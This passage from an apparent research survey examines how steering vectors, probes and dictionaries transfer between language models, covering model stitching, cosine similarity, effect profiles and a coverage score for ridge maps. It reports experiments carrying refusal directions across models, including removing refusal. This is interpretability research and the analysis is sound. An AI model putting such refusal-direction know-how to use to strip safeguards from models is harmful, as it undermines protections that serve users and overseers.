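A probe that reads only $h_2$ is 99.9 per cent accurate in both models, but adding to $h_2$ or deleting it does not change $y$ in either. Fitting methods can easily produce such a direction. Logistic regression usually penalises large weights, and $h_2$ needs only a tenth of the weight that $h_3$ needs to separate the classes equally far. The difference between the class means is $(0, 6, 0.6)$, which points almost entirely along $h_2$, so a push in that direction has about a tenth of the effect of an equal push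 along $h_3$.

### The proof in linear networks

The network in the example could have been built on purpose, but Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) prove in *Not all solutions are created equal* that the same separation between geometry and causal role is possible in general for two-layer linear networks, which compute $\hat y = W_2W_1x$ and have a hidden representation $h=W_1x$. As with a change of coordinates in the residual stream, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible $Q$, changes $h$ but no output. A coordinate's share of the variance therefore doesn't show how important it is. In the three-coordinate model, we could multiply $h_3$ by 10 and have the later layers divide it by 10 again. The model would behave exactly as before, but the third coordinate would now account for $10/109.9$ of the variance, and a dictionary that dropped it would have an FVU of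 0.091 instead of 0.001.

If only $W_2$ changes, the representation stays the same but the network can compute a different function, as happens with the reversed coordinate.

Braun and colleagues write down every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task. If the network only has to solve the task, its hidden representation can be almost anything. They show a solution whose hidden activations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. Two narrower families of solutions fix the representation up to a rotation or reflection. One keeps the weights as small as possible, and the other keeps the activations and output weights as small as possible. Similarity between two networks' representations is informative about their functions only within such families.

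The measure people most often quote for a map is the $R^2$ of a linear regression from one network's activations to another's. In one experiment, $R^2$ was on average only slightly higher between networks that computed the same function than between networks that computed different ones. The type of solution mattered much more. Networks that also passed irrelevant parts of the input into the hidden layer predicted the other networks well, whatever function those computed. So a high $R^2$ may only mean that the source network's activations contain a lot of information about the input.

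There is a reason to expect trained models to be better behaved than this. When Braun and colleagues add small random noise to the weights, the expected loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2+c\right),$$

where $X$ holds the $P$ training inputs and $c$ doesn't depend on the solution. (They scale the noise to make the formula this simple.) The best solutions are then those with small activations and small output weights, one of the two families with a fixed similarity structure. Noise on the inputs doesn't have this effect, and neither does selecting for good performance on new data. If training favours networks that tolerate changes to their weights, independently trained models may well arrive at similar representations for similar functions. Braun and colleagues regard this as a tendency of training and not as something researchers can assume.

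The proofs cover linear networks, but Braun and colleagues found the same freedom in a nonlinear network trained to classify handwritten digits. They changed its hidden activations so that 1,024 of them together looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing any of its predicted labels on the training set.

Transformers have less freedom, because each block rescales the residual stream to a standard length before reading it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) shows that with this normalisation, later layers can fully compensate for a change of coordinates only if it is a rotation or reflection, possibly with one overall rescaling. Multiplying a single coordinate by 10 would therefore slightly change the function the model computes. This limits the number of ways to describe one model, but the later layers of a second model can still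 use the same direction differently.

### Why good stitched performance can mislead as well

Geometric scores ignore what later layers do, so an alternative is to test a representation by passing it through those layers. In model stitching, researchers connect the first part of one network (the sender) to the last part of another (the receiver) through a small linear layer. They freeze both networks, train only the linear layer on the receiver's task, and call the two representations similar if the combined network is about as accurate as the receiver. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, 2023) gave an early reason to doubt this test, reporting that small image networks reached high accuracy even when a late layer of the sender fed a much earlier layer of the receiver.

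Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built pairs of networks that couldn't share any relevant information. They trained a sender on plain patches of ten colours, one per class, and a receiver on greyscale handwritten digits. They then trained a linear layer on the colour patches to connect the two networks. The receiver alone was 99.0 per cent accurate on digits, and the stitched network was 100 per cent accurate on colours at every layer they tried.

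They then replaced the sender's activations with ten clusters of random vectors, one per class, making each cluster by drawing one random vector and adding noise to it 6,000 times. These clusters could also be stitched into a digit network with no loss of accuracy. In a more realistic case, they stitched together a network trained on ImageNet photographs and one trained to recognise bird songs.

The linear layer's task is easy in all these cases. If the sender's activations form ten separate clusters, the layer only has to map each cluster to a place where the receiver produces the right label. Success shows that the sender separates the classes, which random clusters also do. However, the numerical rank of the receiver's activations (roughly, the number of independent directions they span) differed depending on the sender, even when the accuracies were equally good.

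Most of the carried tools in earlier sections use maps fitted to the target's activations, not its behaviour, so Smith and colleagues' result doesn't apply to them directly. It does apply once someone trains the map, or the carried vector itself, until the target behaves as desired. Success is then weak evidence of transfer, as it is for a dictionary trained further on the target.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, argue that the fault lies in training the linear layer on the task. Their alternative, direct matching, fits the layer by least squares to reproduce the receiver's own activations on the same inputs. They compared the two approaches on ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers, all trained on the same images from different random starts. A sensible similarity measure should rate a layer as more similar to itself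 than to any other layer in its network, and should match it with the corresponding layer of a sibling network. The table gives the share of layers for which each measure did so.

| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Sibling network, ResNet | Sibling network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, trained on the task | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
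| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

When Balogh and Jelasity trained stitching on the task, it often rated a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. The training started from the direct-matching solution, which never makes this error, so the training itself caused it. They attribute the error to activations that are unlike any the receiving model normally produces but happen to give the right answer.

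The last column is a reason for caution with language models, which are also transformers. The best measure is right only 34.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8.3 per cent for guessing among the transformer's twelve blocks. Neighbouring blocks of a transformer probably have such similar residual streams that no measure separates them well.

Direct matching, like FVU, doesn't account for whether later layers use a direction. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) makes this criticism and offers two remedies. The simpler one is to train the linear layer to match the receiver's activations at the stitch and at every later layer up to the second-to-last. In the example, an error in $h_3$ that is negligible at the stitch would be large a layer later, where $y$ depends only on $h_3$.

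Their main proposal addresses Smith and colleagues' cases. They adjust random noise until it produces almost the same activation in the sender as a real training image. If the sender uses only colour, the resulting image will have the right colour but no recognisable digit. They then run the unmodified receiver on this image and train the linear layer to reproduce its response. If the receiver also relies on colour, it will respond as it did to the original image, and the stitched network will work on ordinary images. If it relies on shape instead, its responses will be inconsistent and the stitched network will do badly. In their experiments, this method revealed differences that ordinary stitching had missed, including differences between normal networks and networks trained to resist adversarial images.

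Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and their method would be harder to apply to text because words can't be changed in small steps. As a rough substitute, one could search ordinary text for pairs of prompts that the source model represents almost identically at the chosen layer, then check whether the target model responds the same way to both.

### How well cosine similarity predicts an effect

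Many transfer studies report the cosine between the carried direction and the native one. In the three-coordinate model, the directions $(0,1,0.1)$ and $(0,1,-0.1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but pushing along them moves $y$ in opposite directions. Two large measurements address how often something like this happens in real models. Both compare directions within a single model, so the directions share the same coordinates and no map is needed.

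Raj built steering vectors for seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, in each of four models. He then steered towards one behaviour and measured the change in each of the other six at seven depths, using a push of 0.2 times the typical activation length each time. This gave 1,176 measurements. The rank correlation between the cosine of two vectors and the effect of one on the other's behaviour was 0.29. It was positive in all four models, from 0.21 to 0.37, and a permutation test suggests that it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But when Raj compared absolute values, the correlation was 0.04, so the size of the cosine barely predicted the size of the effect.

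Noise may partly explain the weak correlation of 0.29, which accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in rank. At six of the seven depths, steering towards one behaviour changed the others by only 0.006 to 0.016 on average (on a scale where 1 is certainty), and some test sets had fewer than 100 examples. Small effects measured on small samples would correlate weakly with anything.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as giving the opposite of a word. Nadaf computed each vector as the mean activation on prompts with 15 worked examples minus the mean on prompts with none. The study covered 12 tasks, 6 models and 8 phrasings of each task, and Nadaf tested every vector on the seven phrasings it wasn't built from. Nadaf counted a pair of phrasings as a dissociation if their vectors had a cosine above 0.80 but the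 transferred vector gave the right answer less than 40 per cent of the time. Between 34.9 and 77.6 per cent of the pairs met this definition, depending on the model.

Those percentages overstate how often cosine fails, because some function vectors work poorly even on their own phrasing. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the vector for naming an object's colour is right 35.7 per cent of the time on its own phrasing and 36.5 per cent on the others. It loses no accuracy on other phrasings, but any pair with a similar score and a high cosine counts as a dissociation. Nadaf's regression is better evidence against cosine. The task a vector was for explained 40 to 58 per cent of the variation in transfer accuracy, and adding the cosine raised this by at most 1.1 percentage points.

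A map between models can also create cosine similarity by itself. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) used a ridge map to carry refusal directions between models with different architectures. Two random directions normally have a cosine near zero, but a random source direction sent through this map could have a cosine of up to 0.515 with the target's own refusal direction, because the map was biased towards that direction whatever the input. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore subtract the target's refusal direction from the random control after mapping, and conclude that a claim of transfer should rest on behaviour and controls.

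Some results are more favourable to geometry. *Steering Geometry* (2026) compares seven steering methods in two models on human values, and finds a rank correlation of 0.84 between a method's geometric fidelity and how well its effects carry over from one value to others. There are only 14 observations, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.95. The gain in accuracy on the value being steered predicted the same outcome almost as well, at 0.78. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the training examples point in similar directions and the two classes are well separated. Both conditions depend on the data used to build the vector, and are worth checking in the source model before transferring it. The paper also finds that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples differ widely from one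 random sample to the next, whereas samples of 200 to 500 give vectors with a cosine above 0.99. A low cosine between a transferred and a native vector may therefore only mean that one of them was built from too few examples.

These geometric scores don't measure how strongly the receiving side responds to steering. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) applies vectors built in one setting, such as one dataset, to others. The size of the effect correlated strongly with how steerable the new setting was with its own vector (0.87 across types of cue and 0.97 across datasets), but only weakly with how well the transferred vector had worked in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22). These tests also stayed within each model, but a target model that responds strongly to steering could make a mediocre transferred vector look good in the same way.

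### Comparing the whole profile of effects

A single measurement of the intended behaviour is weak evidence that a direction has kept its causal role, because two directions can have the same effect on that behaviour and differ in all their other effects. In this invented example, a native vector and a carried-over vector raise refusals by the same amount. The entries are changes in log-probability.

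| Type of output | Native vector | Carried vector |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | +3 | +3 |
| Apology | +2 | −1 |
| Safety warning | +1 | 0 |
| Clarifying question | 0 | +2 |
| Code | −1 | −2 |
| Joke | −2 | +1 |

Recovery for refusal is 100 per cent, but the rank correlation over all six outputs is 0.31. The transferred vector makes the model refuse through a different mechanism than the native vector does, and is likely to behave differently on new prompts.

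Murphy and Brostow apply this idea to thousands of outputs at once. They start from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change to the activation at one layer changes the final activation. They average it over many texts to get $J$, and give each word $t$ the vector

$$v_t=J^\top u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the direction that the model's last step uses to score the word. To first order, adding a small displacement $\delta$ to the activation changes the word's score by $v_t^\top\delta$, summed over the current and later positions. In the three-coordinate model, the vector for the output $y$ is $(0,0,1)$ in the source and $(0,0,-1)$ in the target, so the reversal is immediately visible, and the zero in the second position shows that pushing $h_2$ does nothing. No labelled examples are needed.

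Researchers fitted a rotation between the word vectors of two language models from different families, using 6,000 words, and tested it on 300 others. For each test word, they added the rotated vector to the receiving model's activations and recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. Adding the vector for "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". They subtracted each vector's average effect and each word's average change, so that words that become more likely whichever vector is added don't inflate the agreement. They then correlated the result with the pattern of changes produced by the receiving model's own vector for the test word.

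Over 56 ordered pairs, the average rank correlation was 0.78 at mid-depth and 0.72 in late layers. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, respectively, and a rotation fitted on shuffled words reached zero or less. So a transferred vector can reproduce most of a native vector's side effects as well as its main effect.

In the same study, Murphy and Brostow compared the side effects of each model's own vector in its own model, and the correlation between models was only 0.44 to 0.45. When carried and native vectors are both tested in the target model, they pass through the same later layers, which probably makes their side effects more similar. Comparing the source with the target removes this advantage, so it is the fairer test of whether the concept plays the same causal role in both models. Random variation would also lower the correlation, so it should be compared with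 the agreement between one model's results on two different sets of prompts.

Murphy and Brostow also found models whose activations match but whose effects don't. Some image models trained without labels or text have activations that align with those of language models. But their word vectors, computed through an added classifier, matched the language models' neighbourhoods less well (0.140) than the word vectors of a baseline with random blocks did (0.174). This fits Usama and Chang's finding that untrained models can have a higher CKA than trained ones. The word-vector method is only a linear approximation averaged over contexts, and its main tests cover single words in base models, not behaviours like refusal that take many tokens.

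Two vectors can work equally well at the output by different routes, so comparing output words is not enough. Nadaf tested for this by applying each model's final scoring step to its middle layers, a technique called the logit lens. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, a function vector for object colours made the right answer readable in this way on 91.8 per cent of prompts, up from 1.2 per cent. In the base Llama model, the vector for capital cities gave the right answer up to 88 per cent of the time, but the answer was readable on at most 7.8 per cent of prompts at any layer. Nadaf infers two different mechanisms.

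The Llama figures call for caution because the gap between the steering and logit lens results may be partly due to scoring. At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's own next-token prediction, so a model that gives the right capital 88 per cent of the time ought to have it among its top ten there. But a steered answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, whereas the logit lens was scored only on the expected next token.

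Chen and colleagues give a more direct example, using a latent that controls an attention head. Attention heads move information between tokens, and a head with no information to move often attends to the token that marks the beginning of the text. A latent that increases attention to this token effectively switches the head off, so it is called an attention-deactivation latent. Chen and colleagues found one in GPT-2 small and mapped it to GPT-2 medium. To test it, they removed only the latent's contribution to the input of one later head and measured how much the head attended to the beginning-of-text token. That attention fell for a head in GPT-2 medium, as it had in GPT-2 small, so the latent had kept its role.

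But in GPT-2 medium the same latent also had the opposite effect on another head, switching it on. Anyone who stopped testing at the first matching head would have concluded that the transfer was faithful. Chen and colleagues call the opposite effect somewhat mysterious. It may have turned up because the larger model has more heads to search. By my count, about 72 heads come after the chosen layer in GPT-2 small and about 224 in GPT-2 medium, which gives a search about three times as many chances to find an unexpected effect. The map may also have blended the latent with another direction that GPT-2 medium uses for something else.

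A comparison of next-token scores could have missed both effects. This kind of latent tends to lie largely in the directions that the model's final scoring step almost ignores (the 2 per cent with the smallest singular values), so it has little direct influence on any word. This latent's component in those directions rose from 0.27 in the small model to 0.77 after mapping. Chen and colleagues count the property as preserved, though such a large increase could also mean that the map changed the latent. They report a clearer success for two entropy latents, which affect how confident a prediction is rather than which word it favours. Both stayed large and remained in the same nearly ignored directions.

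To compare profiles for a carried direction, researchers can proceed as follows:

1. List the effects to record before running anything: the change in probability of a few thousand words, the attention of every later head to the beginning-of-text token, and the score on the intended behaviour.
2. Add the original direction in the source, and the carried and native directions in the target, at equal side effect. Record all the effects on the same prompts.
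3. Remove each direction instead of adding it, and record the effects again. In the three-coordinate model, removing $h_2$ changes nothing, however accurate the probe on it is.
4. Correlate the carried profile with the native one, and the source's profile with the target's.
5. Repeat step 4 with a map fitted on shuffled pairs to get a floor, and with two halves of the prompts in one model to get a ceiling.

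The two correlations in step 4 can disagree. For the reversed coordinate, the carried and native profiles agree perfectly, but the source and target profiles are exact opposites. So the map has carried the right direction, but the source's description of its effect is wrong for the target. Milder versions of this are likely in fine-tuned models, since Galichin and colleagues found that a base model's dictionary still described the chat model well, while the latents for harmful requests were largely different ones.

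## Telling a bad map from a missing concept

If a transferred tool does nothing in the target model, it may have been a poor tool in the source model, or the target may lack the concept. Alternatively, both models may represent the concept, but the map may fail to carry it over because researchers fitted the map on text unlike the text the tool works on. The transferred tool's score looks the same in all three cases, so telling them apart takes more measurements.

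| Source tool, in the source | Native tool, in the target | Carried tool, in the target | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on new text | Any result | Fails | The tool was poor to begin with |
| Works | Fails at every layer tried | Fails | The target lacks the concept, or holds it in a form this kind of tool can't use |
| Works | Works | Fails, but works after a refit on text like the tool's | The map's text |
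| Works | Works | Fails even after the refit | An affine map can't connect the two models' versions of the concept |

The last two rows are the hard cases. Sadeghi and Becker's maps fitted the concept texts poorly, so they decline to conclude for any pair of models that a concept isn't shared.

The cosine with the native direction also can't distinguish a bad map from a missing concept. Sentiment vectors transferred into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, no better than vectors built from shuffled labels. The transferred vectors still had 72 and 70 per cent of the native steering effect.

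### Changing only the text behind the map

A direct way to test the map is to refit it on different text while keeping everything else the same. Armstrong and colleagues did this for all 110 ordered pairs of 11 instruction-tuned models, which came from five families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. They repeated the main experiments with five random seeds, each time redrawing the prompts that defined the tools, the prompts added to the map and the control directions.

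They carried three tools:

- The refusal direction, which they added to the target's activations and scored by how many harmless prompts the target then refused.
- A correctness direction, built from 50 labelled multiple-choice questions. For each question they took the activation for the right answer minus the average activation for the wrong ones. The direction then picks whichever candidate answer projects furthest along it.
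- A sentiment probe, the mean difference between 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews.

Each map was a ridge regression between last-token activations scaled to unit length. The basic version used 5,400 ordinary questions, 600 from each of nine sets covering subjects such as science, law, arithmetic and code. Other versions added unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool works on: harmful and harmless instructions for refusal, candidate answers for correctness, and reviews for sentiment. The table gives recovery for the refusal and correctness tools and accuracy for the sentiment probe. The targets' native sentiment probes average 89.5 per cent accuracy.

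| Map fitted on | Refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Task prompts alone (one seed) | 101% | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Arithmetic problems alone | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
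| Control: random source direction, ordinary-question map | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |
| Control: random direction in the target | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

(As before, zero recovery on ARC means zero-shot accuracy, not guessing.)

Someone reading the refusal column could easily blame the wrong cause. With the ordinary-question map, recovery averaged only 12 per cent when the target was Qwen2.5-7B, as if that model represented refusal in its own way. When the map included task prompts, every target reached at least 97 per cent. In one example, Armstrong and colleagues carried a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.1-70B and asked for three jobs related to computer programming. Llama listed jobs as usual with the ordinary-question map but refused with the other map, as it did under its own refusal direction.

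Refusal needed very little extra text. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts added, average recovery was 102 per cent, and 97 per cent of the 500 runs reached at least 80 per cent, with the weakest at 44 per cent. Most of the weak runs had Llama-3.2-1B as the target, whose small native effect makes the recovery ratio unstable. Correctness improved more slowly as text was added. Recovery on ARC was 43 per cent with 10 questions per dataset, 65 with 25, 77 with 50 and 88 with all 200.

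A more flexible map didn't make up for missing text. A nonlinear kernel regression fitted on the ordinary questions recovered 54 per cent of refusal steering, the same as the linear map. Model size and family mattered little once the map was fitted on task prompts. Llama-3.2-1B's refusal direction recovered 101 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B, and the reverse transfer recovered 96 per cent. The TruthfulQA and sentiment tools also transferred between base and instruction-tuned models, at 93 to 101 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues also tested removing refusal, and the results were broadly similar but less even.

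The study also contains a likely case of a poor source tool. The two smallest models served as sources even though their own correctness directions were too weak for them to count as ARC targets. Recovery from them ranged from −25 to 89 per cent across targets, even with task prompts in the map. Recovery from every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters was 86 per cent or more. The small sources' maps also covered the task less well, so their tools may not fully explain the difference.

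### The coverage score

A ridge map can only learn how two models correspond in directions along which its training text varies. To make this precise, let $X_c$ hold the source activations used to fit the map, one prompt per row, with the average subtracted. The matrix $G=X_c^\top X_c$ measures how much the text varies in each direction. For a tool that is a difference of average activations, $\delta$, and a ridge penalty $\lambda$, the coverage score is

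$$c=\frac{\lVert S\,\delta\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert},\qquad S=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}G.$$

In a direction where the training text has total squared variation $s$, the matrix $S$ multiplies by $s/(s+\lambda)$. This factor is close to 1 if the text varies a lot compared with the penalty $\lambda$, and 0 if the text never varies in that direction. So $c$ is the share of the tool's length that remains after the fit. Computing $c$ requires no labels from the target.

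Now suppose the two models really do correspond linearly, so that $h_T=A\,h_S+b$ plus noise. The native tool is then $A\delta$ on average. The fitted map is $AS$ on average instead of $A$, so the carried tool is $AS\delta$, and the difference between the two is

$$A\delta-AS\delta=\lambda\,A\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\delta.$$

Armstrong and colleagues prove that the angle $\theta$ between the two expected tools satisfies

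$$\sin\theta\le\kappa\sqrt{1-c^2},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert A\delta\rVert}\ge 1,$$

where $\lVert A\rVert$ is the most that $A$ stretches any vector. The proof is short. The part of $\delta$ that the fit loses has a length of at most $\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\lVert\delta\rVert$. $A$ can stretch that part by at most $\lVert A\rVert$, and dividing by the native tool's length gives the bound.

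In a two-coordinate example, suppose the tool is $\delta=(0.6,0.8)$, the penalty is 1, and $A$ is the identity, so the native tool in the target is also $(0.6,0.8)$. The training text varies by 99 along the first coordinate and by 1 along the second. The fit keeps $99/100$ of the first coordinate and $1/2$ of the second, so the carried tool is $(0.594,0.4)$. Coverage is 0.72, and the carried tool points 19 degrees away from the native one. If a few added prompts raise the variation along the second coordinate from 1 to 19, the fit keeps $19/20$ of that coordinate and the carried tool becomes $(0.594,0.76)$. Coverage rises to 0.96, and the angle falls to about 1 degree.

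The factor $\kappa$ depends on the models, so adding more text doesn't change it. Suppose the target model represents everything perpendicular to the tool's direction ten times more strongly than the direction itself. Then $\kappa=10$, and the remaining error of 1 degree grows to 11. High coverage therefore doesn't guarantee a good transfer for every pair of models.

A tool can transfer well even when coverage is low. If the tool in the first case had been $(0,1)$, the fit would have halved its length, giving a coverage of 0.5. Its direction would still have been exactly right, and researchers reset the length anyway. Low coverage is therefore a reason to refit the map on more text before drawing any conclusion about the target.

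### How well coverage predicts recovery

Across more than 16,000 runs, coverage had a rank correlation with recovery of 0.67 for refusal, 0.71 for ARC and 0.68 for TruthfulQA. Its rank correlation with the sentiment probe's accuracy gap was 0.45. For refusal, the relationship looks like a threshold. Runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99 per cent on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4 per cent.

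Those cut-offs shouldn't be reused for other tools. The ordinary-question map has higher average coverage for refusal (0.88) than for TruthfulQA (0.64), yet it recovers less of refusal (54 per cent) than of TruthfulQA (77 per cent). The refusal threshold also rests on only a few kinds of map. Most of the runs below 0.8 probably come from the arithmetic map, whose average coverage is 0.46, and most of those above 0.95 from maps fitted on harmful and harmless prompts. The 16,000 runs also use the same 11 models, so they amount to far fewer than 16,000 independent tests.

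The ARC results show that covering a topic in the map's training data isn't enough. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but the map recovered only 16 per cent of the native gain. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer, and the map had been trained only on questions. Adding candidate answers, without marking which were correct, raised coverage from 0.58 to 0.83 and recovery to 88 per cent.

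If you can run the target model on the tool's own prompts, computing the map's $R^2$ on them is simpler than measuring coverage. This $R^2$ predicted recovery about as well as coverage did, with correlations of 0.74 for refusal and 0.67 for both correctness tests. But coverage also shows which prompts to add before you collect more target activations.

### Building the tool in the target from the same prompts

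Armstrong and colleagues ran the same-prompt control described earlier for all three tools, with and without labels. For the version without labels, they took the direction in which the target's activations varied most. They chose its sign using prompt categories for refusal, zero-shot answers for correctness, and the true labels for sentiment. The figures for refusal and correctness are recovery, and those for sentiment are the difference in accuracy from the target's own full probe.

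| Tool | Prompts | Carried | Built in the target, no labels | Built in the target, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 of each kind | 103% | 92% | 97% |
| Correctness, ARC | 10 questions | 44% | −76% | 70% |
| Correctness, ARC | 200 questions | 88% | −14% | 109% |
| Correctness, TruthfulQA | 200 questions | 98% | 86% | 101% |
| Sentiment | 10 reviews | −3.6 points | −22.3 points | −12.7 points |
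| Sentiment | 256 reviews | +0.8 points | −22.3 points | +1.6 points |

For refusal, the map saves no labelling, because sorting its extra prompts into harmful and harmless is enough to find a refusal direction. For correctness and sentiment, the carried tools clearly beat the label-free alternative, but the saving is modest. On ARC, carrying the direction over saves labelling about 25 questions in the target model. Armstrong and colleagues tried only one label-free method. They didn't test whether a chat model could label film reviews for itself, which it probably could.

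They argue that the refusal result still matters because it shows that the same mechanism exists in both models. Their data suggest a weaker reading. They left out Mistral-7B as a refusal target because it rarely refuses. Even under its own direction, it declines only 20 per cent of harmless prompts. Yet it served as a source for all ten refusal targets, and with the full set of task prompts, every run from every source recovered at least 67 per cent. So a direction from a model that hardly ever refuses makes other models refuse. The direction carried over the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and each target's later layers turned that into a refusal. Mistral seems to have the concept without the behaviour, so it could pass as a target for a harmfulness probe but fail as a target for refusal steering.

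The 0 per cent for random source directions comes from the ordinary-question map, and there is also no such figure for the map fitted with harmful prompts. That map is more likely to push any input towards the target's refusal direction, a bias that Bosco and Srinivasan found in their own ridge map. A map fitted on two groups of prompts would probably send a group's average in one model to the same group's average in the other, even if the pairs were shuffled within each group. Testing random directions on the harmful-prompt map and refitting it on shuffled pairs would take little compute, and would show how much of the 102 per cent depends on a detailed match between the models.

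### Choosing a source model

Sometimes the only map is one fitted on general text, because nobody has prompts from the tool's own region. In that case, coverage doesn't help in choosing which source model to carry the tool from. Among refusal pairs with the same ordinary-question map, the correlation between coverage and recovery was −0.05.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a second label-free measure, map KL. They run both models on held-out ordinary prompts, send the source's last-token activation through the map, rescale it to the target's usual length, and replace the target's own activation with it. The KL divergence between the target's next-token predictions before and after the swap measures how much the map disturbs the target. A lower value suggests a better match between the two models.

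For refusal, map KL is unreliable for comparisons across targets ($\rho=-0.35$, with an interval that includes zero), because some targets react more strongly to any replacement. Within one target, it ranks sources moderately well ($\rho=-0.46$). Picking the source with the lowest map KL for each target raised average refusal recovery from 54 to 67 per cent. The best source chosen with hindsight would have given 80 per cent, so this is about half of the available gain, but it is far short of what 32 suitable prompts achieve. For correctness, the correlation also held across targets (−0.64 on ARC and −0.53 on TruthfulQA).

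### Maps that failed across domains

Coverage also changes how to read an earlier result from the same group. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, fitted linear maps between 20 pairs of models, using 200 questions from either TruthfulQA or a set of arithmetic word problems. On new questions from the same set, average $R^2$ was 0.34 for the TruthfulQA maps and 0.26 for the arithmetic maps. On questions from the other set, it fell to −3.83 and −1.73 respectively. The drop occurred in all 20 pairs, and the paper concluded that the two kinds of reasoning occupy orthogonal subspaces.

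A plain offset can produce an $R^2$ as low as −3.83. If a map sends every question from a new domain to the same point, and that point is twice the domain's typical spread from the domain's true average, the squared error is five times the variance and $R^2$ is −4. A ridge map tends to do something like this, because it ignores directions in which its training text never varied and predicts the training average there. Constant offsets cancel for steering vectors, so a very negative $R^2$ doesn't by itself show that a carried vector points the wrong way. The vector can still fail for lack of coverage, as the refusal direction did with the arithmetic map.

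In the November study, Armstrong and colleagues repeated the test with nine domains and all 110 pairs. Maps fitted on a single domain had an average $R^2$ of 0.48 on that domain and −1.94 on the other eight, and $R^2$ was negative for 90 per cent of the 72 cross-domain combinations. But one map fitted on all nine domains reached 0.47, and it was at most 0.12 below the single-domain map on any domain. When they left one domain out of the fit, $R^2$ on that domain was −0.62. The models correspond in each domain, and one linear map can capture all the correspondences if it is fitted on text from all the domains.

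The new result rules out the more pessimistic reading, that each domain needs a map incompatible with the others, but it doesn't refute the idea of separate subspaces. If arithmetic and factual questions varied in orthogonal directions, a map fitted on one would not cover the other, but a map fitted on both would work. The earlier paper's advice to fit the map on text from the domain where it will run still holds.

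In one experiment, activations mapped from a larger model replaced a smaller model's own. The map's $R^2$ had almost no correlation (−0.07) with how many wrong answers this corrected. $R^2$ is useful for spotting text that the map has never seen, but much less useful for ranking pairs of models.

### Why Syed's mapped directions failed their controls

Random directions often did about as well as the ridge-mapped ones in Syed's study, but had no effect in the study by Armstrong and colleagues. The two studies differ in almost every design choice.

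| Design choice | Syed | Armstrong and colleagues (refusal) |
|---|---|---|
| Text for the map | 115 prompts, also used to build and test the directions | 5,400 questions, with or without task prompts, and separate test prompts |
| Ridge penalty | Fixed at 1 | Chosen by leave-one-out error |
| Direction | Fine-tuned model minus original model, on the same prompts | Harmful minus harmless prompts, in one model |
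| Layer | Last | Halfway, or three quarters for one target |
| Where the vector acts | Last prompt token | Every position |
| Strength | Up to the mapped vector's own length, best of three counted | The native direction's working strength |
| Goal | Less of a behaviour that fine-tuning added | More of a behaviour the target already has |
| Models | 1 to 3 billion parameters | 1 to 72 billion parameters |

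Nobody has changed these one at a time, so the cause is unknown. Model size seems the least likely explanation, since directions transferred to Armstrong and colleagues' two smallest target models worked well. Coverage is a more interesting candidate, because Syed's direction is the change that fine-tuning made, and activations from only one version of a model may hardly vary along it. The paper describes fitting the maps on "aligned activations", which could mean paired activations or those of the original models. If it means those of the original models, coverage could be very low. Computing the coverage score on Syed's data would show whether it was.

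But poor coverage would explain only why the mapped directions carried nothing specific, not why random directions removed so much unwanted code. In the other study, a badly covered refusal direction had no effect. The effect of the random directions could still come from the length of the mapped vectors or the use of the last layer, both discussed earlier, or from the goal of suppressing a behaviour.

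### Beyond single directions

This evidence concerns only single linear directions. Armstrong and colleagues didn't transfer dictionaries or circuits (groups of components that work together on a task), and they never used the correctness and sentiment tools to steer. The proposition also assumes that the two models correspond linearly on the kind of text used to fit the map. Their checks support this for the text they used, where a nonlinear map raised $R^2$ by only about 0.05 and separate linear maps for small neighbourhoods predicted little better than one global map. The proposition gives no way to predict which pairs of models will correspond this way.

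For each latent in a dictionary, one could compute two coverage scores, one for its decoder column and one, using the reverse map, for its encoder row. The scores might show that a map fitted on web text covers the common latents but misses the rare ones, which would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that structural latents transfer more evenly than semantic ones. No one has tested whether these scores predict which latents keep their meaning.

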